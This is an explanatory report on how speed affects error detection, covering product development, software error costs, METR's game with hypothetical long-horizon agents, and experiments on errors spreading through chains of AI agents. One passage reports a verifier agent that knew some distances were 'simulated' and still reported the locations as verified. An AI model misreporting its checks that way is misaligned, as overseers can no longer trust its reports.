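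The causes that concern information also apply to machines. An agent that starts from an unchecked specification inherits its errors, just as a designer does. A program that checks work against a half-finished specification can't detect conflicts with the part that hasn't been written. An unlimited supply of agents would not remove the limit in Ford and Sterman's model, because the agents would still have to wait for the upstream stage to release its work.

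McCarthy's mismatch could become much larger. In the thesis, one team works at most three times as fast as the other. An agent might rewrite one part of a product in minutes while a supplier takes weeks over the part it has to fit, and every test in the meantime would pair a new version of the first part with an old version of the second. McCarthy didn't simulate one team speeding up while the other stays at the same speed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Testing only versions that belong together would probably fix the problem, though this is easier to arrange for software than for motorcycle frames.

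Automation also changes both sides of the rule for safe overlap. Redoing a design takes little effort when agents do it, so downstream work is less sensitive to change, but only while the work stays on a computer. The steep costs at the German car maker came from production tools, and faster designers would have reached the tooling stage sooner, with less of the upstream information settled.

Fast automated work also leaves less to gain from starting a stage early, because overlapping two stages can't save more time than the shorter one takes. If a specification needs ten weeks to settle and the design takes another ten, overlap can save up to ten weeks. If agents can produce the design in a day, overlap can save at most a day, and a team that waits avoids revising the design each time the specification changes during those ten weeks. The team would need some other reason to start early,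 such as learning about the specification from a trial design.

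## When does working fast and correcting later pay off?

The main argument for speed is that people learn from trying things. A rough trial in the first week can show what is wrong with a specification while there is still little to redo. In *The effect of "front-loading" problem-solving on product development performance*, Thomke and Fujimoto (2000) use "front-loading" to mean finding and solving problems earlier in a project.

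A company can find problems earlier by carrying knowledge from one project to the next, for example by recording after each project what went wrong and how people solved it. It can also speed up each round of trial and correction, often with computer simulation. Boeing used software to spot clashes between parts, and Chrysler used similar "digital mock-ups". Before that, engineers sometimes found such clashes only during the first full-scale assembly, or even after it.

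Simulations are usually less accurate than physical prototypes, so most teams need both. Thomke studied chip designers to work out when to switch from simulation to prototypes. A new design has many errors, and simulation finds them with little effort. As the obvious ones disappear, it finds fewer per hour, until an hour of prototype testing finds more. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) reports that an approach with many rounds of experiment outperformed its rival by 220% in development effort. Thomke attributed a little over 43% of that gap to how the designers experimented, so other causes may explain the rest.

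### What the fastest car makers did

Thomke and Fujimoto also worked on a study of the car industry that covered 72 projects in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that companies that brought cars to market sooner also used fewer engineering hours, after adjusting for each car's complexity. The faster companies were therefore not simply using extra staff to go faster.

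Western car makers had nearly caught up with the Japanese by the early 1990s, then fell behind again. Western firms used more three-dimensional design tools and more detailed crash simulations, though Thomke had expected better software to explain the Japanese lead. The Japanese firms started simulating earlier. Some ran their first crash simulation only months after they began laying out the vehicle, while the other firms started months later. Firms that simulated early also gave their engineers physical prototypes sooner.

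Thomke thinks that the early models were probably far from perfect, but that making them forced engineers to talk to each other and solve problems while the design was still easy to change. The comparison can't prove this, because the Japanese firms differed in other ways too, such as having engineers do more of the computer work themselves instead of leaving it to specialists.

The new tools didn't reduce the number of physical prototypes overall. Some managers paid for more simulation, hoping to save on prototypes, then found their engineers building extra ones to check the simulations. Thomke says the engineers' doubts were sometimes justified.

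Fast tools can also push problems into later stages of a project, which Marion and Fixson (2011) call "back-loading" in *The Benefits and Pitfalls of Digital Design Tools*. They surveyed and interviewed 145 firms that use computer-aided design. Some teams skipped exploring different concepts and went straight to a detailed model because they could always change it. They then kept changing it through detailed design and into the start of production. Firms with well-defined early phases that included management reviews used their engineers' time more efficiently. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may do both for other reasons.

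Being able to change designs easily also had a benefit. A manager at one of the firms recalled that designs used to become impossible to change after a certain point, so the company sometimes released poor ones.

### Small batches

Manufacturing provides a different argument for letting work move quickly. In just-in-time production, which Toyota made famous, each stage makes parts only as the next stage needs them. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes it as a paradox that a factory with less inventory can work faster and better, at lower cost and with fewer shortages.

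Stock waiting between two steps delays the discovery of errors. Suppose a press makes 100 brackets an hour, a welder uses them at the same rate, oldest first, and 2,000 brackets are waiting between them. If the press develops a fault, the first bad bracket reaches the welder 20 hours later, by which time the press has made 2,000 bad ones. With only 50 brackets waiting, the welder notices after half an hour, when the press has made 50 bad ones.

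If both stages then work twice as fast, the welder notices in half the time, but the number of bad brackets stays the same:

detection lag = stock ÷ speed

exposed work = speed × detection lag = stock

When a fault can be detected at the next stage, the amount of work exposed to it depends on how much work is waiting between the stages, not on how fast they run. Running the chain faster then has only benefits, as with the instant test in the first section.

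This holds only if both stages speed up together. If the press makes 200 brackets an hour and the welder still uses 100, the stock grows by 100 every hour, and so does the number of brackets at risk. A just-in-time factory prevents this by stopping the press when enough brackets are waiting, so the press stands idle half the time. A company that buys a fast machine or AI agent may not want to leave it idle.

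The welder also has to be able to see the fault, so small batches help more with execution errors, such as a bent bracket, than with input errors, such as a wrong drawing. If the frame was built from the same wrong drawing, the bracket may still fit and the welder may not notice the error.

### METR's game

In early 2026, METR, which studies the capabilities and risks of AI models, used a two-hour game to imagine how its own work would change with much stronger agents. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, ran the game. A manager and two researchers played themselves and kept their real priorities, but pretended to have agents with a "time horizon" of 200 hours.

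An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can manage, measured by how long the task would take a person. The game's agents had a 50% chance of completing a well-defined task that would take a person 200 hours, and an 80% chance of completing a 40-hour one. Real agents at the time had a horizon of about 12 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) test suite were eight hours or longer, so the players were imagining agents well beyond most of what the suite could test.

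Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes. The players typed into a shared spreadsheet what they and their agents were doing each hour, and Kwa decided how well the agents did on tasks that had no clear measure of success. The players completed two simulated days.

Most people guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with the tools of February 2026, which means one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated this. Taking the lower figure, a horizon about 17 times longer made the work three times faster, which gives:

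speed-up ∝ (time horizon)^0.39

At that rate, doubling the horizon makes the work only about 31% faster.

Normally the players might think about an idea for days before building anything. In the game, an agent could build a first version in a couple of hours, so they built first and revised afterwards. They had little reason to build only their best idea when they could build the best three in parallel, but this made it harder to stay organised. One researcher spent the first day sending instructions to agents, then found on the second day that understanding what the other players' agents had built was a full-time job.

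### When would they notice a weak idea?

Kwa then imagined a whole project with such agents, a study of whether AI models can work together to sabotage research. The project takes about 42 days, and the agents work for about 8 hours of that, not counting the time to run the tests. The table shows some of the steps, several of which overlap.

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Think of the idea and write a design | Researcher, with an agent making mock-ups | 2 days |
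| Build the tasks and the experiment | Agent | 3 hours |
| Give provisional approval | METR's leadership | 2 days |
| Run the tests on public models | Agent | 5 days |
| Check a sample of the results | Human contractors | 6 days |
| Grant access to an unreleased model | AI company | 10 days |
| Analyse the results and write a draft | Agent | 1 hour |
| Review the draft | METR's leadership | 5 days |
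| Review the findings before publication | AI company | 14 days |
| Make changes and polish | Agent | 2 hours |

There are about 1,000 hours in 42 days, so agents that worked instantly would shorten the project by less than 1%.

Some weaknesses in a project's idea show up in the first result, for example when a task is so easy that every model passes. In Kwa's timeline, the agent runs one example task while the researcher is still writing the design, so the researcher might notice the weakness within two days. In 2024, building the experiment would have taken more than two weeks, so the same weakness might not have shown up until the third week.

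Other weaknesses take a second person to find. A manager who thinks the question isn't worth asking can say so after about four days, but by then the agent has already built the whole experiment. Previously, the manager would probably have heard about the idea before anyone spent two weeks building it. The objection now comes no sooner and at a later stage of the project, although the team loses only three hours of an agent's work.

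The AI company might see a problem that nobody at METR can see, but it reads the findings near the end, when the tests are complete and the agents have little left to do except make corrections. Making the agents faster barely changes when the company raises the problem. Most of the loss is in the tests and in other people's time. The tests on public models alone involve 10,000 runs of a million tokens (short pieces of text) each.

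This was a game with three players, and the 42-day project was Kwa's own illustration. Nobody built anything, so the game couldn't show whether real prototypes would have exposed the weak ideas. Two simulated days were also too short for most outside feedback to arrive.

Building several ideas at once has a precedent at Toyota, whose engineers compare a range of designs and narrow it down as they learn. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, teams that commit to their first idea discover its problems one by one as the drawings pass from department to department, and they keep fixing it until time runs out. Michael Kennedy sums up Toyota's approach as "Test first, then design" in Machine Design's *How to Develop Products like Toyota*.

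A team can use fast prototypes to choose between ideas, for example by building three versions and dropping two. It can also use them to revise a single version 20 times, but then it may be refining an idea it should have abandoned.

### Do late errors cost more to fix?

Correcting later is a bad plan if late corrections cost far more than early ones, and software engineers have long believed that they do. *An Ounce of Prevention* (McConnell, 2001) cites the highest published ratio McConnell had seen, from Barry Boehm and Philip Papaccio in 1988. They reported that correcting an error in the requirements, which state what a program should do, could cost 50 to 200 times as much once the program was in use as it would have soon after the error was made.

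In 1981 Boehm published a well-known curve showing how the cost of fixing a software error rises the later it is found. He used data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. For large projects the cost rose about a hundredfold even before delivery. His curve for small projects was flatter.

A later NASA study, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), found a similar pattern. It set the cost of fixing a requirements error straight away at 1 unit. The cost rose to 3–8 units during design, 7–16 during building, 21–78 during testing, and between 29 and more than 1,500 once the system was in operation. The figures combine three estimation methods, one of which used a hypothetical project, and are for systems like a large spacecraft or a military aircraft.

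Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the belief through the literature and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They could no longer access the data behind the older studies. They also criticised a table in the NASA paper that lists nine sources as studies of error costs. Only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. The table surveys earlier work, so this doesn't refute NASA's own estimates, but it shows how little independent evidence there was.

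They then looked at 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their time in minutes, along with the stage at which somebody made each error and the stage at which somebody removed it. These are the results for requirements errors:

| Stage at which the team removed the error | Median time per error | One in ten took longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 minutes | 42 minutes |
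| Design inspection | 9 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Code inspection | 13 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Test of single units | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Test of units together | 33 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Test of the whole system | 24 minutes | 126 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers found a clear increase in fix time for only one kind of error. Planning errors took 24 minutes to fix in unit tests, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review.

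The study is good evidence against a hundredfold rise in the time per error before delivery in projects like these, but weaker evidence that there was no rise, because the times varied so much that a doubling or tripling could be hard to detect. The method may also understate how long some errors took. The researchers divided the time a team spent on a session by the number of errors it removed, so if a five-hour test exposed one deep mistake and nine trivial ones, all ten would count as half an hour each. About a quarter of the errors were in documentation, and the study did not separate serious errors from minor ones.

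The projects were mostly short, with a median length of 61 days, and the median team had six people. All of them used a method with frequent inspections and coaching, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. The data also exclude the period after delivery, for which the classic claim gives its largest ratios.

NASA estimated what errors cost in large systems with a lot of hardware, up to and including operation, while Menzies and colleagues measured minutes of work on small software projects before release, so there is no reason to expect the same curve. The German car maker's rule of thumb, that a change costs ten times more after each step in toolmaking, is close to NASA's pattern because the tools are physical.

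Menzies and colleagues suggest that the steep rise may be limited to very large systems or to the days of punch cards, and that modern tools make old code easier to change. They expect some decisions to remain expensive to change. A navy can't easily change the basic design of an aircraft carrier once construction has begun, but it can keep changing the radar display software as long as the connections between the software and the ship are well defined.

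### When redoing the work is cheap

AI agents reduce the cost of redoing work, which weakens one reason for thinking carefully before starting. Careful thought pays when:

share of ideas it rules out × cost of discovering the flaw later > cost of thinking

Suppose half of a team's ideas are bad, and spending two days thinking about each idea exposes half of the bad ones. Thinking first then saves the team from building one idea in four. If building takes ten working days, this saves an average of 2.5 days per idea, slightly more than the two days spent thinking. If an agent can build the idea in three hours, thinking first saves an average of only 45 minutes, so the players in METR's game had good reason to build first.

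This assumes that building a prototype exposes the flaw. Suppose instead that one idea in ten has a flaw that thinking would reveal but a prototype would not, and that the flaw ruins a 42-day project at the end. Thinking first then saves about four days per idea on average, so it is once again worthwhile, even though the prototype takes only three hours to build.

Agents make it faster to redo work after a late error, but somebody still has to work out what went wrong, and the error may have done harm before anyone found it. A wrong dose in a medical program takes a moment to correct, but by then patients have already received it. As redoing work gets faster, this harm makes up more of an error's total effect, so the hours of work lost become a worse guide to how much the error matters.

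Late fixes can also damage other projects. Laura Black, who studied a manufacturing company, hypothesised that moving engineers to fix the products closest to launch leaves fewer engineers for the early testing of other products, which then reach launch with more faults. Agents could relieve this shortage if they can do the fixing, but not if the fixes need the few people who understand the product.

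### What correcting later depends on

Working fast and correcting later first requires feedback that is both quick and accurate. Quick feedback can mislead if it is inaccurate, as the faulty template for the Hubble mirror did. The car engineers built extra prototypes to check their simulations because the simulations alone were not accurate enough.

Tom Cunningham, one of the players in METR's game, proposed getting quicker feedback by attaching to each report an agent's guesses about what colleagues would say, what a planned survey would find and how the public would react. The researcher would revise the report in response to these guesses before sending it to real reviewers, which could save them from pointing out obvious problems. But an agent that has accepted a wrong assumption may well predict that reviewers will accept it too, so the guesses are probably least useful for catching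 input errors. If a team relies on a guessed survey result and never runs the survey, the guess can itself become an input error.

The second requirement is that people can undo their work. Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook replaced its entire program every day in about 30 minutes, so a fault could be gone by the next release. An agent can rewrite a report just as easily, but it can't unsend an email or take back secrets that someone has read. Many projects include both reversible and irreversible steps. In Kwa's imagined project, the team can revise the analysis as often as it likes before publishing it, but after that other people may rely on it.

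People also need a record of what depended on what, so that when they correct a figure, they can find everything that used it. Cunningham thinks agents should build a graph that links each input, through every stage of processing, to the final report. A team that finds a wrong figure in one source could then redo the 40 pages that rely on it and leave the other 960 alone.

If redoing the work takes little enough effort, the team could run everything again from the corrected figure. This is safer than searching for the affected pages by hand, but it can erase improvements that people made along the way. Cunningham notes that nobody has settled how an agent should store a person's feedback so that it carries over to the next version, or how widely the agent should apply it. The feedback may also rest on a misunderstanding. If the agent then applied it to every later version, it would spread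 a new input error, which the team would also need the record to trace.

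## How far does an early error travel through a chain of AI agents?

In 2026, several groups planted errors in the work of AI agents to see when the errors would be caught. Researchers can't run that test on a shipyard's staff by planting wrong figures in its drawings.

In the simplest chain, each agent is a language model with its own role, and the text it writes is the next agent's input. Often the next agent gets only that text, without the source documents or any note of how certain a figure was.

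In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain like this for financial reports. A Researcher copies figures from a company's official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns the results into a few hundred words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for contradictions.

Suppose the Researcher puts Boeing's cost of goods sold at $71.2 billion when the filing lists $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can see the mistake. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%, and checking this requires two years of figures and some arithmetic. The Writer then attributes the higher costs to disrupted supply chains, a claim that matches no single line of the filing. The Reviewer doesn't have the filing, so it finds the report consistent and approves it.

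The Researcher made an execution error, which became an input error for the other three agents. They all did their jobs correctly.

### What a late check can still find

Singh and Pawar ran the chain on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about company filings, each with a known answer. As soon as the Researcher finished its text for a question, a program planted two or three errors in it, 346 across all the questions. The program moved dollar amounts up or down by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

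After each stage, GPT-4o audited the text and flagged suspicious claims without access to the right answers. A simple program also compared the numbers in the text with reference values.

| Text checked | GPT-4o flagged | Program flagged | At least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

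The largest fall came at the first handover, where figures turned into calculations. The Reviewer made little difference.

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to recognise as their form changes. This is plausible, but part of the fall in detection may occur simply because some of the wrong figures drop out of the text. When they later ran the chain without any checks, 96.8% of the planted figures were in the Researcher's text and only 60.7% were in the final report. GPT-4o can't flag a missing figure, yet the detection rates count all 346 errors at every stage. If as many figures dropped out in the first experiment, GPT-4o flagged about 74% of those still present after the first stage and 84% after the last, so it didn't get worse at detecting them. The two experiments used different models as agents, so this is only a rough check.

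A figure can also still affect the report after it has been dropped. The 8.3% rise may remain after the $71.2 billion is gone, and a count of wrong figures would not include it.

Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o either, and a judge that flagged every number would score 100%.

They also showed the Researcher's text to four other models. Qwen3.5-397B did best, flagging 87.0% of the errors, while Llama-3-70B flagged 51.4%. All four were better at spotting wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts. Without the filing, a model can only judge whether a number is plausible. An extra 12 points on a profit margin often looks odd, but a cost 13% too high looks normal for a company like Boeing.

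### Gates at the handovers

The main experiment compared three versions of the chain, this time with Gemini 2.5 Flash as every agent. One had no checks, another had a check after the last agent, and the third had a gate at each of the three handovers. Each gate marked wrong figures and passed the corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | Check at the end | Three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
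| Reports with no planted errors left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates removed most of the errors, but the comparison with the end check is unfair because the end check could report a wrong figure but no agent was left to correct it. The gap between 60.7% and 58.4% is therefore probably due to chance. Singh and Pawar conclude that when you verify matters more than whether you do. To test that, they would need an end check that sent the report back to the agents with a list of wrong figures.

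*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) reports a similar gap for a different system. Checks at every stage cut the spread of errors by 82.1%, compared with 18.5% for detectors that looked only at the output. Mishra designed the system that checks every stage, so an independent test would be useful here too.

Singh and Pawar's gates also had reference values, so the 16.2% is the result for gates that have the right answers. In a real chain, the filing could supply those values, but this wouldn't help if the filing was wrong or the user had asked about the wrong year.

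When a gate caught an error, the next agent had the right figure available, but in 87 of 266 cases it removed the wrong figure without replacing it. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score, which measured only a report's internal consistency. A consistent report that used the wrong figure of $71.2 billion could therefore score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

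### Why three gates caught little more than one

The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar multiply the shares that escaped each gate to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

The measured share was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to rounding and changes of format, but the multiplication also assumes that the gates are independent, and they weren't. All three gates together caught 76.9%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first gate alone. The later gates therefore caught about 6% of what the first one missed, whereas independent gates would have caught about 57%.

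This isn't surprising, because all three gates used the same method. If the program couldn't match a figure at the first handover, it usually couldn't match it at the next. A gate that worked differently, for example by recalculating the Analyst's ratios from the filing, might have added more.

The second gate may still have helped as a reminder. Although the first gate had flagged three-quarters of the errors, 70.2% of the wrong figures were still in the Analyst's text. After the second gate, only 24.6% were in the Writer's. But the Analyst may have been quoting wrong figures in order to correct them, and the 70.2% would include those. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this kind of miscount in a team of travel-planning agents. Singh and Pawar didn't run the chain with only the first gate, so we can't tell how much the second one contributed.

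The third gate flagged 10.7% of the original errors, but only 24.6% were still in the text by then, so it caught more than 40% of those it could have found. They take the gate's low rate as a sign that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are part of the prose, but the rate is also low because few errors were left to find.

### When another copy of the fact exists

In Singh and Pawar's chain, an agent with a wrong figure had nothing to compare it with. Other experiments suggest that the lack of a comparison matters a lot.

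*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of organising a team of agents, including a chain, a vote and a debate. The agents answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers planted an error either in the input shared by all the agents or in one agent's input.

An error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error at a single agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points. Even the most accurate of the three models lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong.

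Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the error in Renfe's tunnel clearances. When only one agent has a wrong fact, the others may have the right one and contradict or outvote it, but if the error is in the brief they all share, adding agents doesn't add an independent source to check it against.

Something similar happens within a single agent's memory. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers changed values that an agent had stored. A wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 points when nothing else in memory contained the answer, but by only 10 points when other records or images did.

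*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that errors can shrink along a chain. Each agent saw the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. Over three agents, an error score that runs from 0 to 1 fell from 0.422 to 0.272. When the researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the changes corrected or weakened a false claim, and 7.3% made one worse.

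However, the paper's average scores for GPT-5.3 and Llama-3-70B are identical to those for the first and third positions in the chain, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama-3-70B always went third. The score may have fallen because Llama's answers score lower in any position. Running the same models in a different order would be a simple way to test this. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which is odd if the agents were mainly correcting facts. The researchers' explanation is that later agents also deleted or spoiled some true claims.

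A team's structure also affects whether anyone compares the agents' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team. Errors in the record of the agents' steps multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently, and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked their results before combining them. These figures measure errors in the steps, not how many tasks failed because of them. The independent agents didn't read each other's work, so the 17.2 figure doesn't measure how much one error grows as it passes down a chain.

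Kim and colleagues' results for planning tasks are more relevant to chains, because each step in these tasks depends on the earlier ones. Every kind of team they tested did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents in a team have to condense the history of the task into messages to each other, whereas a single agent has access to all of it.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

A later agent that doubts the answer it receives must still find a better one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) measured these two abilities separately. They had models debate maths and science questions or review their own answers, and counted every changed answer as a detection. In debate, the models changed about 1% to 21% of answers, and 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong.

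Most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so they didn't necessarily do harm. Debate raised GPT-4.1's score on competition maths from 37% to 45%. These were also hard problems that the models had already got wrong once, whereas a figure miscopied from a filing is much easier to correct once somebody has found it.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long office tasks that involve several programs. They collected runs in which an agent had made an error and failed, restored the computer to its state at the error or up to 25 steps later, and let the same agent continue without a warning.

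No model noticed its error in more than 44.0% of cases at any starting point, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts. Runs in which the agent recognised a problem succeeded only slightly more often than the others (15.6% compared with 12.2%). Agents often identified the error but did not repair the damaged file or record.

GPT 5.5's completion rate did not fall steadily as more work was built on the error. It completed 20.1% of the tasks when it took over right after the error, 25.5% when it took over 20 steps later and 18.9% when it took over 25 steps later. The comparison is rough because the later starting points exclude shorter runs.

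This test was hard because it used only errors that the agents had failed to fix the first time. Training can also improve recovery. After Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of successful repairs, it detected 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%. None of these studies covers the stronger models released since.

Agents sometimes recover from their errors in ordinary work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that the agent made and then repaired an error in 39% to 44% of successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs, both successful and failed. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

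Results varied widely with the kind of work. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these comparisons directional because some samples were small. If they hold up, good tests matter more than an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes.

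In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered 18% of the way through and typically took another two-thirds of the run to show. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the locations as verified. Perkin-Elmer's staff had similarly dismissed their own contrary readings.

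Wang and colleagues used an AI model to read the runs. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and in 59% of those the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake. But people haven't yet checked the model's other judgements, such as whether the agents ignored evidence. The study also covered only failed runs, so its figures describe how errors get through but not how often.

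### From stages to hours

These experiments varied the number of stages, the organisation of the team or the place where the error entered, but none ran the same chain at two speeds. They are still relevant to speed because a fast chain can finish every stage before a person looks at any of them.

Singh and Pawar's Gemini agents took 3 to 5 seconds each, so a report passed through all four in 12 to 20 seconds. Suppose people did the same work at one stage a day, and a manager read whatever was ready each evening. On the first evening, the manager would see the Researcher's figures and could compare them with the filing. If agents did the work, the manager would instead see a report that had already gone through three more stages and been approved.

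If the manager did as well as GPT-4o, their chance of spotting an error that evening would fall from 72.0% to 50.9%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has tested human readers on these reports, and part of the fall may come from figures that dropped out.

In 60% of the failures that Hu and colleagues could date, the first sign of the error came at the last step. A faster agent reaches that step sooner, but its output waits just as long for someone to read it. If a chain produces a report every 20 seconds from the same faulty data file, and someone reads the first one eight hours later, up to 1,440 reports contain the error.

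Automatic gates avoid this wait. Singh and Pawar's three gates added a total of about 0.9 seconds per report. If a person spent five minutes at each handover instead, the same 20-second job would take about 15 minutes.

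## What has happened to error detection in software teams since AI sped up coding?

Most of the field evidence on AI's effects over months rather than minutes comes from software teams, because they adopted AI early and their tools record every change they make.

A code change starts as a request, for example to add free delivery to an online shop. A developer writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read before it joins the shared program. Once a reviewer approves it, the developer merges it into that program. The team later releases a new version, and customers use it. An error can surface at any of these stages.

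AI has mainly sped up writing code. Some teams have also automated part of code review, but customers report faults no faster than before.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

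AI probably doesn't explain all of that. The researchers put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times when they compared developers with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same month. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so other firms may gain less. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Review changed a lot over the same period:

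| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before, there were now 310, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Roughly 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the original 100, so they did more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the pull requests.

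Review also got slower. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than 66 hours from first edit to merging. That figure later fell, but mostly because fewer changes went through careful review. Among pull requests that a reviewer commented on, one in ten took more than 73 hours in 2026, up from 63 before the surge.

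Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that cancel an earlier one) fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within a week than they were for other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to follow it with a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, not with repairs in particular.

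He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they accept that they can't rule out slower damage. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, a developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The developers may have been fixing old faults that they never had time for, or new ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the company's list of reported faults.

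### Do more changes reach customers?

Teams that open more pull requests don't necessarily make more releases. CircleCI (2026), which sells a service that builds and tests software automatically, analysed 28 million runs by more than 22,000 organisations in September 2025. Average activity was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the busiest teams accounted for most of the increase, and the median team's activity rose only 4%.

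Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sponsored the analysis, adds that the median team's activity rose by 15% on side branches, where developers work on separate copies of the code, but fell by 7% on the main branch, the shared version they release from. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and teams took an average of 72 minutes to recover from a failure.

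Both companies sell help with this problem, so they have a reason to stress it. A low success rate could mean that teams write worse code, or that their tests catch more faults. If an automatic test fails and the team fixes the fault 72 minutes later, the detection lag is short and no customer sees the fault.

Problems after release are a better sign of what gets past the tests. DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in mid-2025. Its report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), links more use of AI to faster delivery and more "instability", measured by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. In the previous year's survey, more use of AI was linked to slower delivery and less stability.

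DORA estimates that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses more AI will report more instability (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). This comparison between people shows a correlation in survey answers, and teams that already release in a hurry may also be keener on AI. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved before stability, since teams are always under pressure to move faster.

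DORA's result and the flat revert rate at He's company can both be right, though they seem to conflict. When a release goes wrong, a team can either undo the change or quickly add another that repairs it. A repair adds to DORA's measure of instability but doesn't count as a revert.

An earlier Carnegie Mellon study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used a method similar to He's on open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) summarises its result for 807 projects as a temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity. Complex code can be correct, but it is harder to read, which could make later errors harder to spot.

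### How reviewers describe the change

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. They asked experienced developers to compare how they review code now with how they did before AI-assisted coding.

| Compared with before | Agreed | Said the opposite |
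|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than I want more often | 47% | 19% |
| Authors can't explain their changes more often | 49% | 26% |
| Code is subtly wrong more often | 40% | 26% |
| Descriptions lack needed context more often | 20% | 47% |
| I put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |

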